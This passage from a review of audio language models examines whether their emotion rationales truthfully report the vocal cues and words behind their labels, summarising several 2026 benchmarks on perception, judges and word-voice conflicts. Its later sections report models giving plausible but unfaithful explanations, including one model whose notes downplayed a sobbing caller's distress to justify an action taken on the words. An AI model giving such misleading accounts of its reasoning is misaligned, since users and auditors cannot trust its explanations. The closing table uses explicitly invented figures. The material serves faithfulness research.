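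The best baseline depends on the purpose. A model that receives a single clip cannot know how the man usually speaks, so comparing him with other men is a fairer test of its perception. Comparing him with his own other recordings reveals more about his emotional state because it removes the effect of a naturally deep voice. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) applied this second approach to recordings of people who read neutral sentences aloud, most of them in pain from holding a hand in ice water. They subtracted each speaker's average from all 88 features and found that 34 varied with the pain the speaker reported. Loudness, pitch and changes in the mix of frequencies had the strongest associations. This baseline requires several recordings per speaker, so it can be used with acted datasets but not with a single uploaded clip.

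### Six descriptions of one voice

Wang and colleagues compare models on the woman in the line, and their reference rationale describes her pitch as low and her energy and pace as normal. These claims can be checked against the recording.

| Model | Pitch | Energy | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionThinker | Low (true) | Low (false) | Normal (true) |
| MiniCPM-O | No claim about level | Low (false) | Normal (true) |
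| Phi-4-Multimodal | High (false) | High (false) | Fast (false) |
| Qwen2-Audio | High (false) | No claim | No claim |
| GLM-4-Voice | No claim | No claim | Slow (false) |
| BLSP-Emo | No claim | No claim | No claim |

Only three of the ten claims match the reference. Even this small count required judgement, because "low-key" in MiniCPM-O's description of the energy could mean that it was low or merely that she was not loud. A sentence in the output of another model, DIVA, describes the pace as moderate and the delivery as slow, so an auditor would have to decide whether that is one claim or two.

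### How well models perceive the voice

A model may give a false description because it can't perceive the property it describes. Wang and colleagues tested this perception directly by asking questions such as "What is the pitch level of this speech?" about 1,000 recordings. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with EmotionThinker-Base, a version of it they had trained on about 500 hours of speech with questions about pitch, energy, speed, intonation and stress.

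| Property | Qwen2.5-Omni | EmotionThinker-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25.7% | 75.1% |
| Energy | 27.7% | 69.4% |
| Speed | 29.9% | 68.7% |
| Intonation | 25.8% | 60.3% |
| Stress | 30.2% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues don't state how many answers the model could choose from. If the options were low, normal and high, guessing would score about 33%, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored lower than that on pitch, energy and speed. If there were four options, its pitch score was about the same as guessing.

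Part of the difference may come from the baseline. The correct answers depend on the cut-offs in Wang and colleagues' software, which EmotionThinker-Base learned in training. Qwen2.5-Omni could perceive a pitch correctly but use "high" differently. However, Li and colleagues' pain study asked models to detect large, controlled changes in acoustic cues, and Qwen2.5-Omni was near chance on several of them, so it also seems to have a problem with perception.

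Even after training, errors accumulate when a paragraph describes several cues. If mistakes about pitch, energy and speed were independent, EmotionThinker-Base would get all three right for about 36% of recordings (0.751 × 0.694 × 0.687), and Qwen2.5-Omni for about 2%. Listing more cues makes a rationale look better supported, but also makes it more likely to contain an error.

### Convincing accounts of the wrong voice

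Readers can find a rationale persuasive even when the model perceived the voice poorly. Four reviewers gave Qwen2.5-Omni 2.4 out of 5 for factual alignment (whether the explanation matches the recording) and 4.2 for interpretative quality (how clearly and convincingly it connects the cues to the emotion). The table lists the reviewers' ratings for all five models beside those GPT-4o gave on the full test set.

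| Model | Facts, reviewers | Facts, GPT-4o | Interpretation, reviewers | Interpretation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP-Emo | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| OSUM-EChat | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| EmotionThinker | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Every model scored higher for interpretation than for facts, and the gap was largest in the reviewers' ratings of Qwen2.5-Omni. The scoring scheme allows such a gap. GPT-4o, for instance, was told to let factual errors affect only the factual score, so a rationale that calls a quiet speaker loud and infers anger can earn full marks for interpretation.

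A model can write such a rationale without perceiving how this speaker sounds. It only needs to know how angry people usually sound, which it can learn from text. Someone who reads the rationale without playing the recording can judge only whether the inference makes sense, and for Qwen2.5-Omni it usually did. The sample is small, but the difference of 1.8 points is large on a five-point scale.

### How often free descriptions are wrong

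In *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) automated claim-by-claim checking of the emotion descriptions that 19 models produced, mostly from video. They define an emotion hallucination as an incorrect or unsupported statement in such a description. One language model split each description into claims and sorted them into six groups, including facial expression, body movement and voice. Other models then judged whether the evidence supported each claim. The error rate for a group is the share of its claims that these judges rejected. Nine of the 19 models could process sound, and the table gives the rates for seven of them.

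| Model | Voice | Facial expression | Body movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Omni | 67.6% | 25.4% | 59.2% |
| AffectGPT | 53.0% | 37.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.8% | No video | No video |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24.8% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 23.6% | 6.5% | 15.5% |
| HumanOmni | 17.0% | 30.1% | 55.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen-Omni models were wrong about voices nearly four times as often as about faces. R1-Omni and AffectGPT, which specialise in emotion, did worse than the general-purpose models. In one example, R1-Omni described a "high-pitched and aggressive" tone with rising volume and inferred anger, although the correct emotion was sadness. The invented vocal cues fitted the wrong emotion, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the cues or the label.

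These error rates don't count what a model leaves out. HumanOmni has the lowest rate for voices, but a model can get a low rate by making only a few safe claims, so the number of claims should appear alongside the rate.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan et al., 2026) examines models' reasoning about speech, music and other sounds. It divides 3,872 pieces of reasoning from six models into 23,497 steps. Two audio-capable models annotated the steps, and people reviewed samples or disputed cases. The annotations mark 41.3% of the steps as wrong. Of these, 32% were wrong about whether a sound was present, and 27% misdescribed an acoustic attribute, a category that includes pitch, volume, tone and emotion. The first error usually came in the second or third step. Errors in connecting the evidence to the answer were more common in later steps.

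Zhao and colleagues mark a step that follows an error as wrong only if it introduces a new mistake or treats the earlier one as fact. Suppose a model falsely writes "her energy is low" in its rationale for an emotion label. If it then writes "low energy often accompanies sadness", that sentence could still be correct, but "her low energy shows that she is sad" would be wrong because it repeats the false premise. An auditor needs a similar rule to avoid penalising one misperception several times or missing its consequences.

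### Longer reasoning and false perception

If models perceive sound poorly, more reasoning could give them more opportunities to go wrong. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, tested this with recordings from MMAR, the benchmark of speech, music and other sounds mentioned earlier. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a caption for each recording, then compared the sounds named in a model's reasoning with the caption. It sorted them into relevant sounds that the model used correctly (M), invented or misidentified sounds (H), real sounds that the model misused (U) and real but irrelevant sounds that it mentioned harmlessly (N). Perception accuracy was

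M / (M + H + U + N)

In four open models, this accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer, eventually to zero, and the accuracy of the final answers also fell. Mao and colleagues call this audio perception decay. They found no such trend in Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o-Audio, so longer reasoning does not always cause it.

However, the formula exaggerates the decline. If the question is about a car and the model correctly mentions wind in the background, its perception accuracy falls, because the wind adds to N but not to M. Longer reasoning has more room for such remarks. A rising share of invented sounds would be clearer evidence of decay. Difficult recordings may also cause both long reasoning and mistakes. A researcher could separate these effects for emotion rationales by asking for a short and a long rationale for the same recording and comparing the share of false claims in each.

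### Whether the judge can hear

Most of these studies rely on LLM judges, language models that score another model's output. A judge without access to the recording can check only what its written reference material covers.

Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *SEABED*, had Claude Opus 4.8 audit the reasoning that three models gave for questions about Southeast Asian speech. It sorted each piece of reasoning into one of four categories:

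- Grounded: it cites specific audible content that supports the model's answer and is consistent with the transcript.
- Partial: it combines some real evidence with unsupported leaps.
- Ungrounded: it is generic, eliminates options or restates the answer.
- Contradictory: it argues for a different answer from the one given.

The last category concerns agreement and the others concern evidence, so a single "grounding" score would combine two questions that this section and the previous one treat separately. Across all tasks, 75.7% of correct answers came with grounded reasoning and 15.1% with ungrounded or contradictory reasoning.

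On the emotion questions, the judge rated the reasoning as grounded for 35 of the 38 correct answers from MERaLiON-3, a model built for the region. Rajgarhia and colleagues infer that regional training improved its perception of emotion. But the judge received a transcript and metadata without the recording. A transcript does not show pitch or loudness, so unless the metadata did, the judge could not have detected a false claim of "low pitch". The audit's category for perception errors in wrong answers covers misheard words and numbers but does not mention misjudged tone.

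The judges in the five studies had different evidence.

| Study | Judge | Evidence about the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Measured levels of pitch, energy and speed, but no audio |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3 | The recording, for Qwen2.5-Omni |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus, then people | The recording |
| Mao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | A caption that the same model wrote from the recording |
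| Rajgarhia and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | A transcript and metadata, but no audio |

Access to the recording does not make a judge reliable. Zhao and colleagues tested how well 11 models could mark the wrong steps in their benchmark without marking correct ones. For errors about acoustic attributes, the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 43.9 and 38.6, both below the 44.6 from random marking. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 71.9. Yet Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni to judge claims about voices, including its own. Their automatic scores correlated well with those of three experts on 100 samples (0.84), but that figure covers all six groups of claims, so it doesn't show how well the judge assessed voices.

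Having a model check its own description is also a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1 were all worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. A model that misperceives a voice when describing it may well misperceive it again when checking the description.

GPT-4o, by contrast, could check "low pitch" without any audio because its prompt included the measured pitch level. But the prompt also included the correct emotion and a reference explanation that GPT-4o had written, and a rationale had to be better than that reference to get the top score. This setup may favour text that resembles GPT-4o's own, and EmotionThinker was trained on such text.

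Judges may also favour fluent text. None of the five studies tests this directly, and the ratings in the EmotionThinker comparison are inconclusive. The reviewers rated Qwen2.5-Omni's interpretations far higher than GPT-4o did, while GPT-4o gave BLSP-Emo nearly twice the reviewers' score for facts. An auditor can test a judge by changing "low" to "high" in a well-written rationale, which should lower the factual score. Separately, making the prose clumsy while keeping the facts should not change that score. Wang and colleagues deliberately varied the facts and fluency of the rationales they generated to train the reward model described in a later section.

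The safest arrangement gives the language model as little to judge as possible. The model can split the rationale into claims and match each term to an acoustic measure, such as "quiet" to loudness, while software measures the recording and applies the cut-offs. People can then review the phrases that don't clearly match any measure.

### True descriptions that fit any sad voice

A rationale can also pass this check by describing a stereotype, such as the quiet voice that often goes with sadness. An auditor can estimate this effect by checking each rationale against other recordings with the same label. If, for example, 70% of the claims were true of the recordings they describe and 68% were true of other sad recordings, the descriptions would contain almost nothing specific to the speaker. A model can write a description even when the recording contains no voice, as Audio Flamingo 3 did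 for silent files.

A model may describe a voice accurately and specifically without having used those cues to choose the label. In the pain study by Li and colleagues, the stronger models could detect most of the changes in loudness, pitch and other cues when asked, but they still did no better than chance at telling from the voice whether a speaker was in pain. Such a model could correctly describe a voice as quiet but choose "sad" because of what the speaker said. Measuring the recording would confirm that the voice was quiet, but not whether the quietness affected the label. To find out which evidence the model used, a researcher has to make the words and the voice suggest different emotions.

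## Testing whether the voice or the words decided the label

If a model labels a recording of a woman "sad" and keeps that label when the same words are spoken cheerfully, angrily or in a flat synthetic voice, the words were enough to produce the label. An explanation based only on her low pitch is then wrong, even if her pitch is measurably low.

Even then, the model may have used both the words and the voice, since both suggest in the original recording that she is unhappy. The test shows only that the model did not need the voice. A rationale that mentioned both would be fair, but one that mentioned only the voice would leave out the words, which were enough on their own to produce the label.

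Researchers use three kinds of recordings to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. In the first, actors speak neutral sentences emotionally, so only the voice carries the emotion. In the second, the words and the voice conflict, as when someone says "I'm so happy" in a sad voice. The third kind contains no words, only laughter, sighs or gasps.

A wrong label means something different in each design. If a model labels an angrily spoken neutral sentence "neutral", it may have followed the words or failed to perceive the anger. When words and voice conflict, a label that matches the words suggests the model relied on them, but a model that cannot perceive the emotion in the voice would give the same label. An error on wordless sounds suggests poor perception or a badly designed question.

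### LISTEN

The LISTEN benchmark, from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), uses all three designs. Its neutral sentences come from five acted datasets, including RAVDESS and CREMA-D, its examples where voice and words conflict are sarcastic lines from television, and its wordless sounds come from IEMOCAP. The paper reports on six models, but Qwen3-Instruct accepts only text, so five models took the tests that involve sound. The table gives their accuracy.

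| Model | Neutral sentences, audio | Neutral sentences, audio and transcript | Sarcasm, audio | Wordless sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Guessing every option equally often | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
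| Always giving the commonest label | 16.9% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

The two baselines lead to different conclusions. All five models beat random guessing on wordless sounds, but every one of them would have scored higher by giving the commonest label each time. Chen and colleagues therefore add a third baseline, which asks how often a model would be right if it kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to recordings at random:

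expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of recordings labeled i. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this baseline is 10.9% on neutral sentences and 11.4% on wordless sounds. Its scores are well above both, so the model extracted some emotional information from the sound.

Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% (second column of results), even though a transcript adds almost no information to a recording that already contains the speaker's words. With audio alone, the model labelled 38% of the angry recordings "anger" and 48% "neutral". With the transcript, it labelled 11% "anger" and 76% "neutral". Part of the drop may come from the instruction, because the audio-only prompts ask about the speaker's voice, while most of the combined prompts ask the model to consider the words and the voice together. Gemini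 2.5 Pro did better with the transcript.

In one sarcasm example, a speaker calls a party "fantastic" and adds that hearing about it "never gets old". The correct label for the voice is anger, but the model answered "excitement", apparently taking the words literally. Across the whole sarcasm set, however, the models mostly chose "ridicule" or "frustration". A model could infer ridicule from the exaggerated wording as well as from the delivery, so we can't tell from these labels whether it used the words or the voice.

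The test's wording and labels may partly explain the low scores on wordless sounds. One sample recording contains only laughter, but the model was asked what emotion "the literal meaning of this statement" conveys. Its answer, "happiness", counted as an error because the reference label is "excitement", although the common four-way version of IEMOCAP merges the two.

### DEAF

A speech synthesiser allows a cleaner conflict than sarcasm. For the emotion part of their benchmark, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, used 104 English sentences that software had read in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. In 936 of the 1,248 clips, the voice does not match the sentence. The models had to describe the emotional tone of the speaker's voice in their own words, at three levels of interference:

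- Level 1: the spoken words conflict with the voice.
- Level 2: the words and the voice agree, but the written prompt names a different emotion. For a happy voice, it states that "the speaker sounds very sad and melancholic".
- Level 3: the words conflict with the voice, and the prompt supports the words.

DeepSeek-R1 classified each answer as correct (matching the voice), a trap (matching the misleading text) or other. The table shows how often the emotion answers were correct.

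| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 19.2% | 3.4% |
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

A model that couldn't perceive the emotion and guessed at random among the four options would score about 25%. No model exceeded 14.6% at Level 1 or 3.4% at Level 3, so something must have drawn the answers away from the voice. Qwen3-Omni reached 25.9% at Level 2, but this isn't evidence that it listened to the voice, because the words agree with the voice at that level and a model that ignored the prompt could have taken the correct answer from the words.

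The text dominance score measures how often the misleading text prevailed:

text dominance = trap answers / all answers

For GPT-4o-Audio, the rate was 64.7% at Level 1, 94.8% at Level 2 and 99.7% at Level 3. When the prompt named the correct emotion instead, the model answered correctly 93.6% of the time. Its answers evidently followed the prompt whether the prompt was right or wrong.

Xiong and colleagues treat a different figure, the acoustic robustness score, as their main result. It combines accuracy with acoustic sensitivity, which is the share of cases where the judge's verdict differs between a clip whose voice matches the words and one whose voice does not:

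robustness = 2 × accuracy × sensitivity / (accuracy + sensitivity)

This score has a serious flaw, because sensitivity tracks changes in the verdict rather than in the answer. A model that uses only the words would call a happy sentence "happy" whether the voice is happy or sad. That answer is correct for the happy voice and a trap answer for the sad voice, so the model's sensitivity would be 100% even though it ignored the voice. A model that always judged the voice correctly would have a sensitivity of zero, and therefore a robustness score of zero.

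For example, on the benchmark's Level 1 questions about the speaker's age and gender, SALMONN answered 72.8% correctly but received a lower robustness score (39.6) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.1), which answered only 54.7% correctly. The flaw matters less for emotion, where accuracy is very low and accuracy and the robustness score rank the seven models in the same order at Level 1, but plain accuracy is still the safer figure. The flaw also undermines the paper's conclusion that models perceive the voice and then override it. Xiong and colleagues cite sensitivity above 60% as evidence for this, but a model that perceived nothing could score just as high.

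The recordings were also difficult for people. Four annotators heard 100 of the Level 1 emotion clips and chose the intended emotion in 51.7% of their votes. On clips where at least three agreed, their accuracy was 69.4%. People did far better than any model, but the comparison is not exact because they chose from a list while the models answered freely. A perfect score is not a realistic target for these synthetic voices.

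Because the models answered freely, a few of the printed answers include reasons. At Level 3, GPT-4o-Audio received a recording of a happy voice, but both the spoken words and the prompt suggested anger. It answered that the speaker was angry and frustrated and added, "The intensity and sharpness in their voice likely reflect those feelings." The answer first mentions the context, which did influence the label, but then describes the voice as angry too. DEAF does not score such statements, so this example does not show how common they are.

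### Following the text or failing to hear

A high rate of text dominance can mean that a model ignored the voice or that it could not perceive the voice well enough to use it. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) measured both text dominance and voice perception in six open models. They paired acted recordings, whose emotion labels came from RAVDESS, with written text that suggested a different emotion, and also tested the models on the recordings alone. Random guessing among the eight emotions would be correct 12.5% of the time.

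| Model | Correct from audio alone | Followed the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Audex | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.1% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| SALMONN | 15.0% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 13.5% | 93.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.9% | 78.3% |

The last three models labelled the recordings about as accurately as chance, so they lost little information from the voice by following the text. Audex and Qwen2-Audio identified the emotion in the voice more than half the time when it was the only evidence, but almost always followed the text when the two disagreed. A voice-based rationale from either model would be especially suspect in those cases, because the model can evidently recognise many of the emotions it disregards.

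These conflicts come from text the researchers added, not from the speaker's own words. The added text resembles a misleading caption, or a call-centre note that describes a customer as angry before the model receives the call. A user who supplies no such text may see less text dominance than these rates suggest. A later section covers what happens inside the models during these conflicts.

### The evidence from RAVDESS

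The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that some audio models use the voice more than the conflict tests alone might imply. Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 64.8% of RAVDESS recordings correctly, although the recordings use fixed sentences whose wording doesn't indicate the emotion. Qwen2-Audio scored 65.0% and Kimi-Audio 61.1%. Other models did poorly, including Phi-4-Multimodal at 17.6% and GLM-4-Voice at 19.7%.

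Yet on LISTEN's neutral sentences, which include RAVDESS recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 34.0%. Several differences could explain the gap.

The mix of recordings is probably the largest reason the scores differ. LISTEN combines RAVDESS with four other datasets, and its score is an average over all of them. Banerjee and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their audio-only test with eight emotions, Qwen2-Audio scored 54.1%, which is much closer to its 65.0% in Wang and colleagues' comparison than to any score on LISTEN's mixture. Phi-4-Multimodal and SALMONN also do badly in both studies. But this evidence is indirect, because neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a score for Qwen2.5-Omni on RAVDESS alone.

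However, the mix of datasets can't easily explain everything. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 52.5% in Wang and colleagues' comparison on SAVEE, another dataset in LISTEN's mixture. If its RAVDESS and SAVEE scores both carried over to LISTEN, the model must have done much worse on the other three datasets. SAVEE is a weaker control than RAVDESS because some of its sentences are spoken with only one emotion.

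The answer options also affect the score. LISTEN's question about a RAVDESS recording offers both "calm" and "neutral", and Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 78% of the calm recordings "neutral" when it received only audio. If Wang and colleagues merged the two categories, they would have counted those answers as correct. With eight equally common emotions, merging would add about ten points, a substantial part of the gap but not all of it.

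Finally, the prompts differed. LISTEN asked for one option from a list, while Wang and colleagues, at least when they assessed reasoning, asked for a justification based on the speaker, the voice and the words. That request might direct a model towards the voice. The simplest test would be to run one model on LISTEN's RAVDESS recordings with both prompts and both sets of options.

Both studies found that Qwen2.5-Omni performed above chance on neutral sentences, which is evidence that the voice affects its labels, though they disagree about how much. An explanation from the model that cites the voice could therefore be broadly right. It would be less trustworthy if it cited a low pitch, because the model did no better than guessing when Wang and colleagues asked it directly about pitch levels.

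### Mismatches in ordinary speech

Synthetic conflicts and fixed sentences are unlike most conversation. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, instead looked for natural mismatches between words and voice. They used software to rate how pleasant, energetic and dominant each transcript and each voice seemed. A larger gap between the two sets of ratings gave a higher mismatch score. The scores correlated moderately well with human judgements (0.65).

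Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 with the transcript and the audio on three datasets. With each one-standard-deviation increase in the mismatch score, the odds of a wrong label rose by 25% on eNTERFACE'05 (acted sentences written to express an emotion), 15% on MELD and 20% on CMU-MOSEI (unscripted opinion videos). The results for Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice on MELD and CMU-MOSEI were too uncertain to establish an effect.

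Conflicting voices may have caused errors on eNTERFACE'05, where a larger mismatch between voice and words went with fewer errors when the model had only the transcript and more errors when it also had the audio. On MELD and CMU-MOSEI, the association between larger mismatches and more errors was about as strong without the audio, so those utterances may have been harder to label from their words. An increase in errors also doesn't show whether the voice or the words decided any particular label.

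Accuracy can also hide the voice's influence. Adding audio changed 34% to 38% of GLM-4-Voice's labels on eNTERFACE'05, but its accuracy fell slightly. A rationale that attributed a label to the voice might therefore have been faithful even though the voice didn't improve accuracy. On MELD, gpt-audio-1.5 scored 59.7% from the transcript alone and 58.0% with audio added, using the simpler of two prompts. A model can therefore reach a typical score on MELD without any sound, so a good score there is not evidence that the voice decided the labels.

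Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured more directly what a recording contributes beyond its words. They had a synthetic voice read the transcript of each recording, and subtracted a model's accuracy on the synthetic reading from its accuracy on the original. They also measured how much accuracy rose when they added the recording to a written transcript. The table shows averages for 30 tasks about a recording as a whole. About a third concern emotion, sentiment or sarcasm, and the rest cover properties such as the speaker's age or the background.

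| Model | Accuracy with the recording | Gain over a synthetic reading | Gain over a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Gemma-4 12B | 34.7% | −0.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.7% | 18.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 23.8 points |

A synthetic reading may mislead a model by sounding unnatural, and a written transcript may make the model rely less on the sound. Because the two comparisons have different weaknesses but mostly agree, the overall pattern is credible. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains nearly three times as much from the recording as the average open model. These averages don't isolate emotion, so they can't show how much Gemini's emotion labels depend on the voice.

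### Systems from autumn 2026

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) covers the most recent systems, 28 voice systems tested in September 2026. Instead of labeling an emotion, each system had to choose an action during a call. In each of the 183 scenarios, the words stay the same while the sound changes. In one scenario, a caller who owes money says, "I can do forty dollars today." The right action is to take the payment if the caller sounds calm, but to start a hardship review if the caller is sobbing.

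To find out whether the sound matters, Mangla compares each system with a pipeline that transcribes the call and passes only the text to a language model:

gain = (score with audio − score with transcript) − (the same difference for the pipeline)

The second difference corrects for transcription mistakes, which can change an action even when the system doesn't use the voice. Of the 23 systems that could also run on a transcript, 11 had a gain reliably above zero. Under a stricter count, a system succeeds only if it acts correctly on both versions of a call. A system that received identical text for both would score zero because it would choose the same action twice. The best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 35% of the 130 scenarios that allow this comparison.

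The systems recognised vocal cues better than they acted on them. Four leading systems, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni, identified the cues about as often as human volunteers, scoring 0.77 against 0.79 after a correction for guessing. But most of the clips were selected because a Gemini model had recognised the cue. On 39 clips that people had validated, the systems scored 0.35 and the volunteers 0.75. Nearly all the speech also came from one synthetic voice, so the claim of human-level recognition is weakly supported.

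Even when the leading systems recognised a caller's state, they sometimes acted on the words instead. They did so in 6% of cases of acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, and in 52% of cases of quieter states, such as confusion or resignation. Choosing an action also requires judging which response is right, so this result does not apply directly to labels. It does suggest that an auditor should report results separately for each emotion, since a model might use the voice for panic and the words for resignation.

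Newer models are not always better at following the voice. In DEAF, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate on emotion than Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three levels. Mangla likewise found that a newer release did not reliably act on the audio more than an older one in the same family.

### What the models wrote about their reasons

Most of these studies recorded labels without rationales, so they show what can decide a label but not whether a model reports it.

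| Study | Comparison of words and voice | What the models returned |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Neutral, conflicting or absent words | A choice from a list |
| Xiong and colleagues | Synthetic voices and misleading prompts | A free answer, scored only for the emotion |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Recordings with conflicting text | Emotion labels, and free descriptions from one model |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed sentences, with no added conflict | A label and a rationale |
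| Jing and Laban | Natural mismatches | A label |
| Peng and colleagues | Real recordings and synthetic readings | A choice or a short answer |
| Mangla | The same words with different sounds | An action, and written notes from one model |

The notes from Mangla's additional experiment come closest to the evidence an auditor needs. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how the caller sounded before it chose an action. On emotional calls where it then followed the words rather than the voice, its note usually played down the emotion, for example by describing a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". Another language model identified 30 notes that understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state. In 22 of those cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash had identified the cue correctly when asked to choose from a list.

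The notes therefore made the chosen action look more reasonable than the recording did. Mangla acknowledges that the model also reasons in text that users cannot see, so it may have justified a choice it had already made. It might instead have written a weak description and then acted on it. The experiment covers one model and one prompt, and it cannot show which explanation is correct.

An auditor could measure how often a model's rationales are wrong by collecting them for several readings of each sentence. Suppose actors read 100 emotional sentences in angry, sad and cheerful voices, and in repeated trials the model gives the same label to all three readings of 60 of them. For those 60 sentences, the words were enough to determine the label. If the rationales for 45 of them cite only the speaker's tone, three quarters give the wrong reason. For the other 40 sentences, a change of voice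 changes the label, so a rationale that cites only the words would be incomplete.

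## Testing whether the rationale names the cue that moved the label

Even when the voice clearly determines the label, the rationale may cite the wrong vocal cue. An angry reading of a sentence is usually louder, higher and faster than a sad one, so swapping one reading for the other changes several cues at once. If the label also changes, a rationale that cites pitch may be right, or loudness alone may have caused the change. To find out, a researcher has to change one cue and keep the rest of the recording the same.

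### Editing one cue at a time

Fixed-sentence recordings such as those in RAVDESS and CREMA-D suit this test because their words favour no emotion. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model each clip and record the label and the rationale.
2. Make a copy in which one cue differs. Raising the loudness by 6 dB, for example, doubles the height of the sound wave.
3. Make a sham edit, which is a copy that goes through the same processing but keeps the cue at its original level.
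4. Measure the copies to confirm that the intended cue changed and the others stayed roughly the same.
5. Give the model the copies with the same prompt, and record the new labels and rationales.
6. Repeat this for other cues, including some that the rationales rarely mention.

Each cue then gets two numbers:

effect = share of labels that change after the edit − share that change after the sham edit

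naming rate = share of rationales that cite the cue

If the rationales are faithful about cues, they should often name the cues that have a large effect on the label and rarely name those that have no effect.

The sham edit is needed because labels also change for other reasons. A model may give a different label the second time it receives the same clip. Software that changes pitch also has to take the voice apart and rebuild it, which can make it sound slightly robotic. Without a sham edit, a label change caused by the robotic sound would be counted as an effect of pitch. Ideally, each edit has its own sham. For a pitch edit, the sham should be the voice rebuilt at its original pitch. Changing the volume only multiplies the signal by a constant, so its sham measures little besides the model's inconsistency.

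Li and colleagues edited ten cues in this way for their pain study. They kept the overall level constant for every edit except the loudness edit, and recorded which unrelated feature each edit disturbed most. They also made rebuilt versions with no net change as sham edits. They dropped jitter, shimmer and breathiness because about 9% to 10% of the pairs they checked showed no change in the target measurement. An auditor may therefore have no reliable way to test a rationale that calls a voice "shaky" or "breathy".

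Generating a new clip is easier than editing an old one, but it gives less control. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026) tested three speech generators that accept written instructions. Asking for a lower pitch reduced the average pitch by about 5 to 7 Hz. But in two of them, a neutral instruction and a nonsense instruction each shifted at least five of the eight acoustic measurements. An auditor who uses such a generator should compare the lower-pitched clip with one generated from a neutral instruction, not with the original recording.

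The edits should also be similar in size. A 6 dB change in loudness may change more labels than a 2% change in pitch only because it is more noticeable. One solution is to shift every cue by the same number of standard deviations, calculated from the speaker's other recordings.

An auditor who edits only the cue that the rationale names can miss a cue that matters more. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, found this with mixtures of everyday sounds. They asked eight audio models whether a particular sound was present, then removed that sound or one of the others and asked again. In one mixture, Qwen3-Omni correctly detected a creaking door. Its score for "present" fell from 3.63 to 2.87 when they removed the door, but to 0.88 when they removed the footsteps instead.

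Such conflicts, in which the version without the sound scored at least as high as some version that still contained it, affected 6.3% of the correct answers. If Zhang and colleagues had removed only the sound in question and checked whether the score fell, they would have missed 42.5% of the conflicts. Vocal cues are harder to test than sounds in a mixture because a researcher cannot delete a voice's pitch the way they can delete footsteps.

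### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor runs the test on 200 fixed-sentence clips and obtains the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Edit | Labels that change | Effect | Rationales that cite the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 10 of 200 (5%) | None, by definition | Not applicable |
| Loudness | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 points | 6 of the 40 changed cases (15%) |
| Pitch | 12 of 200 (6%) | 1 point | 160 of all 200 (80%) |

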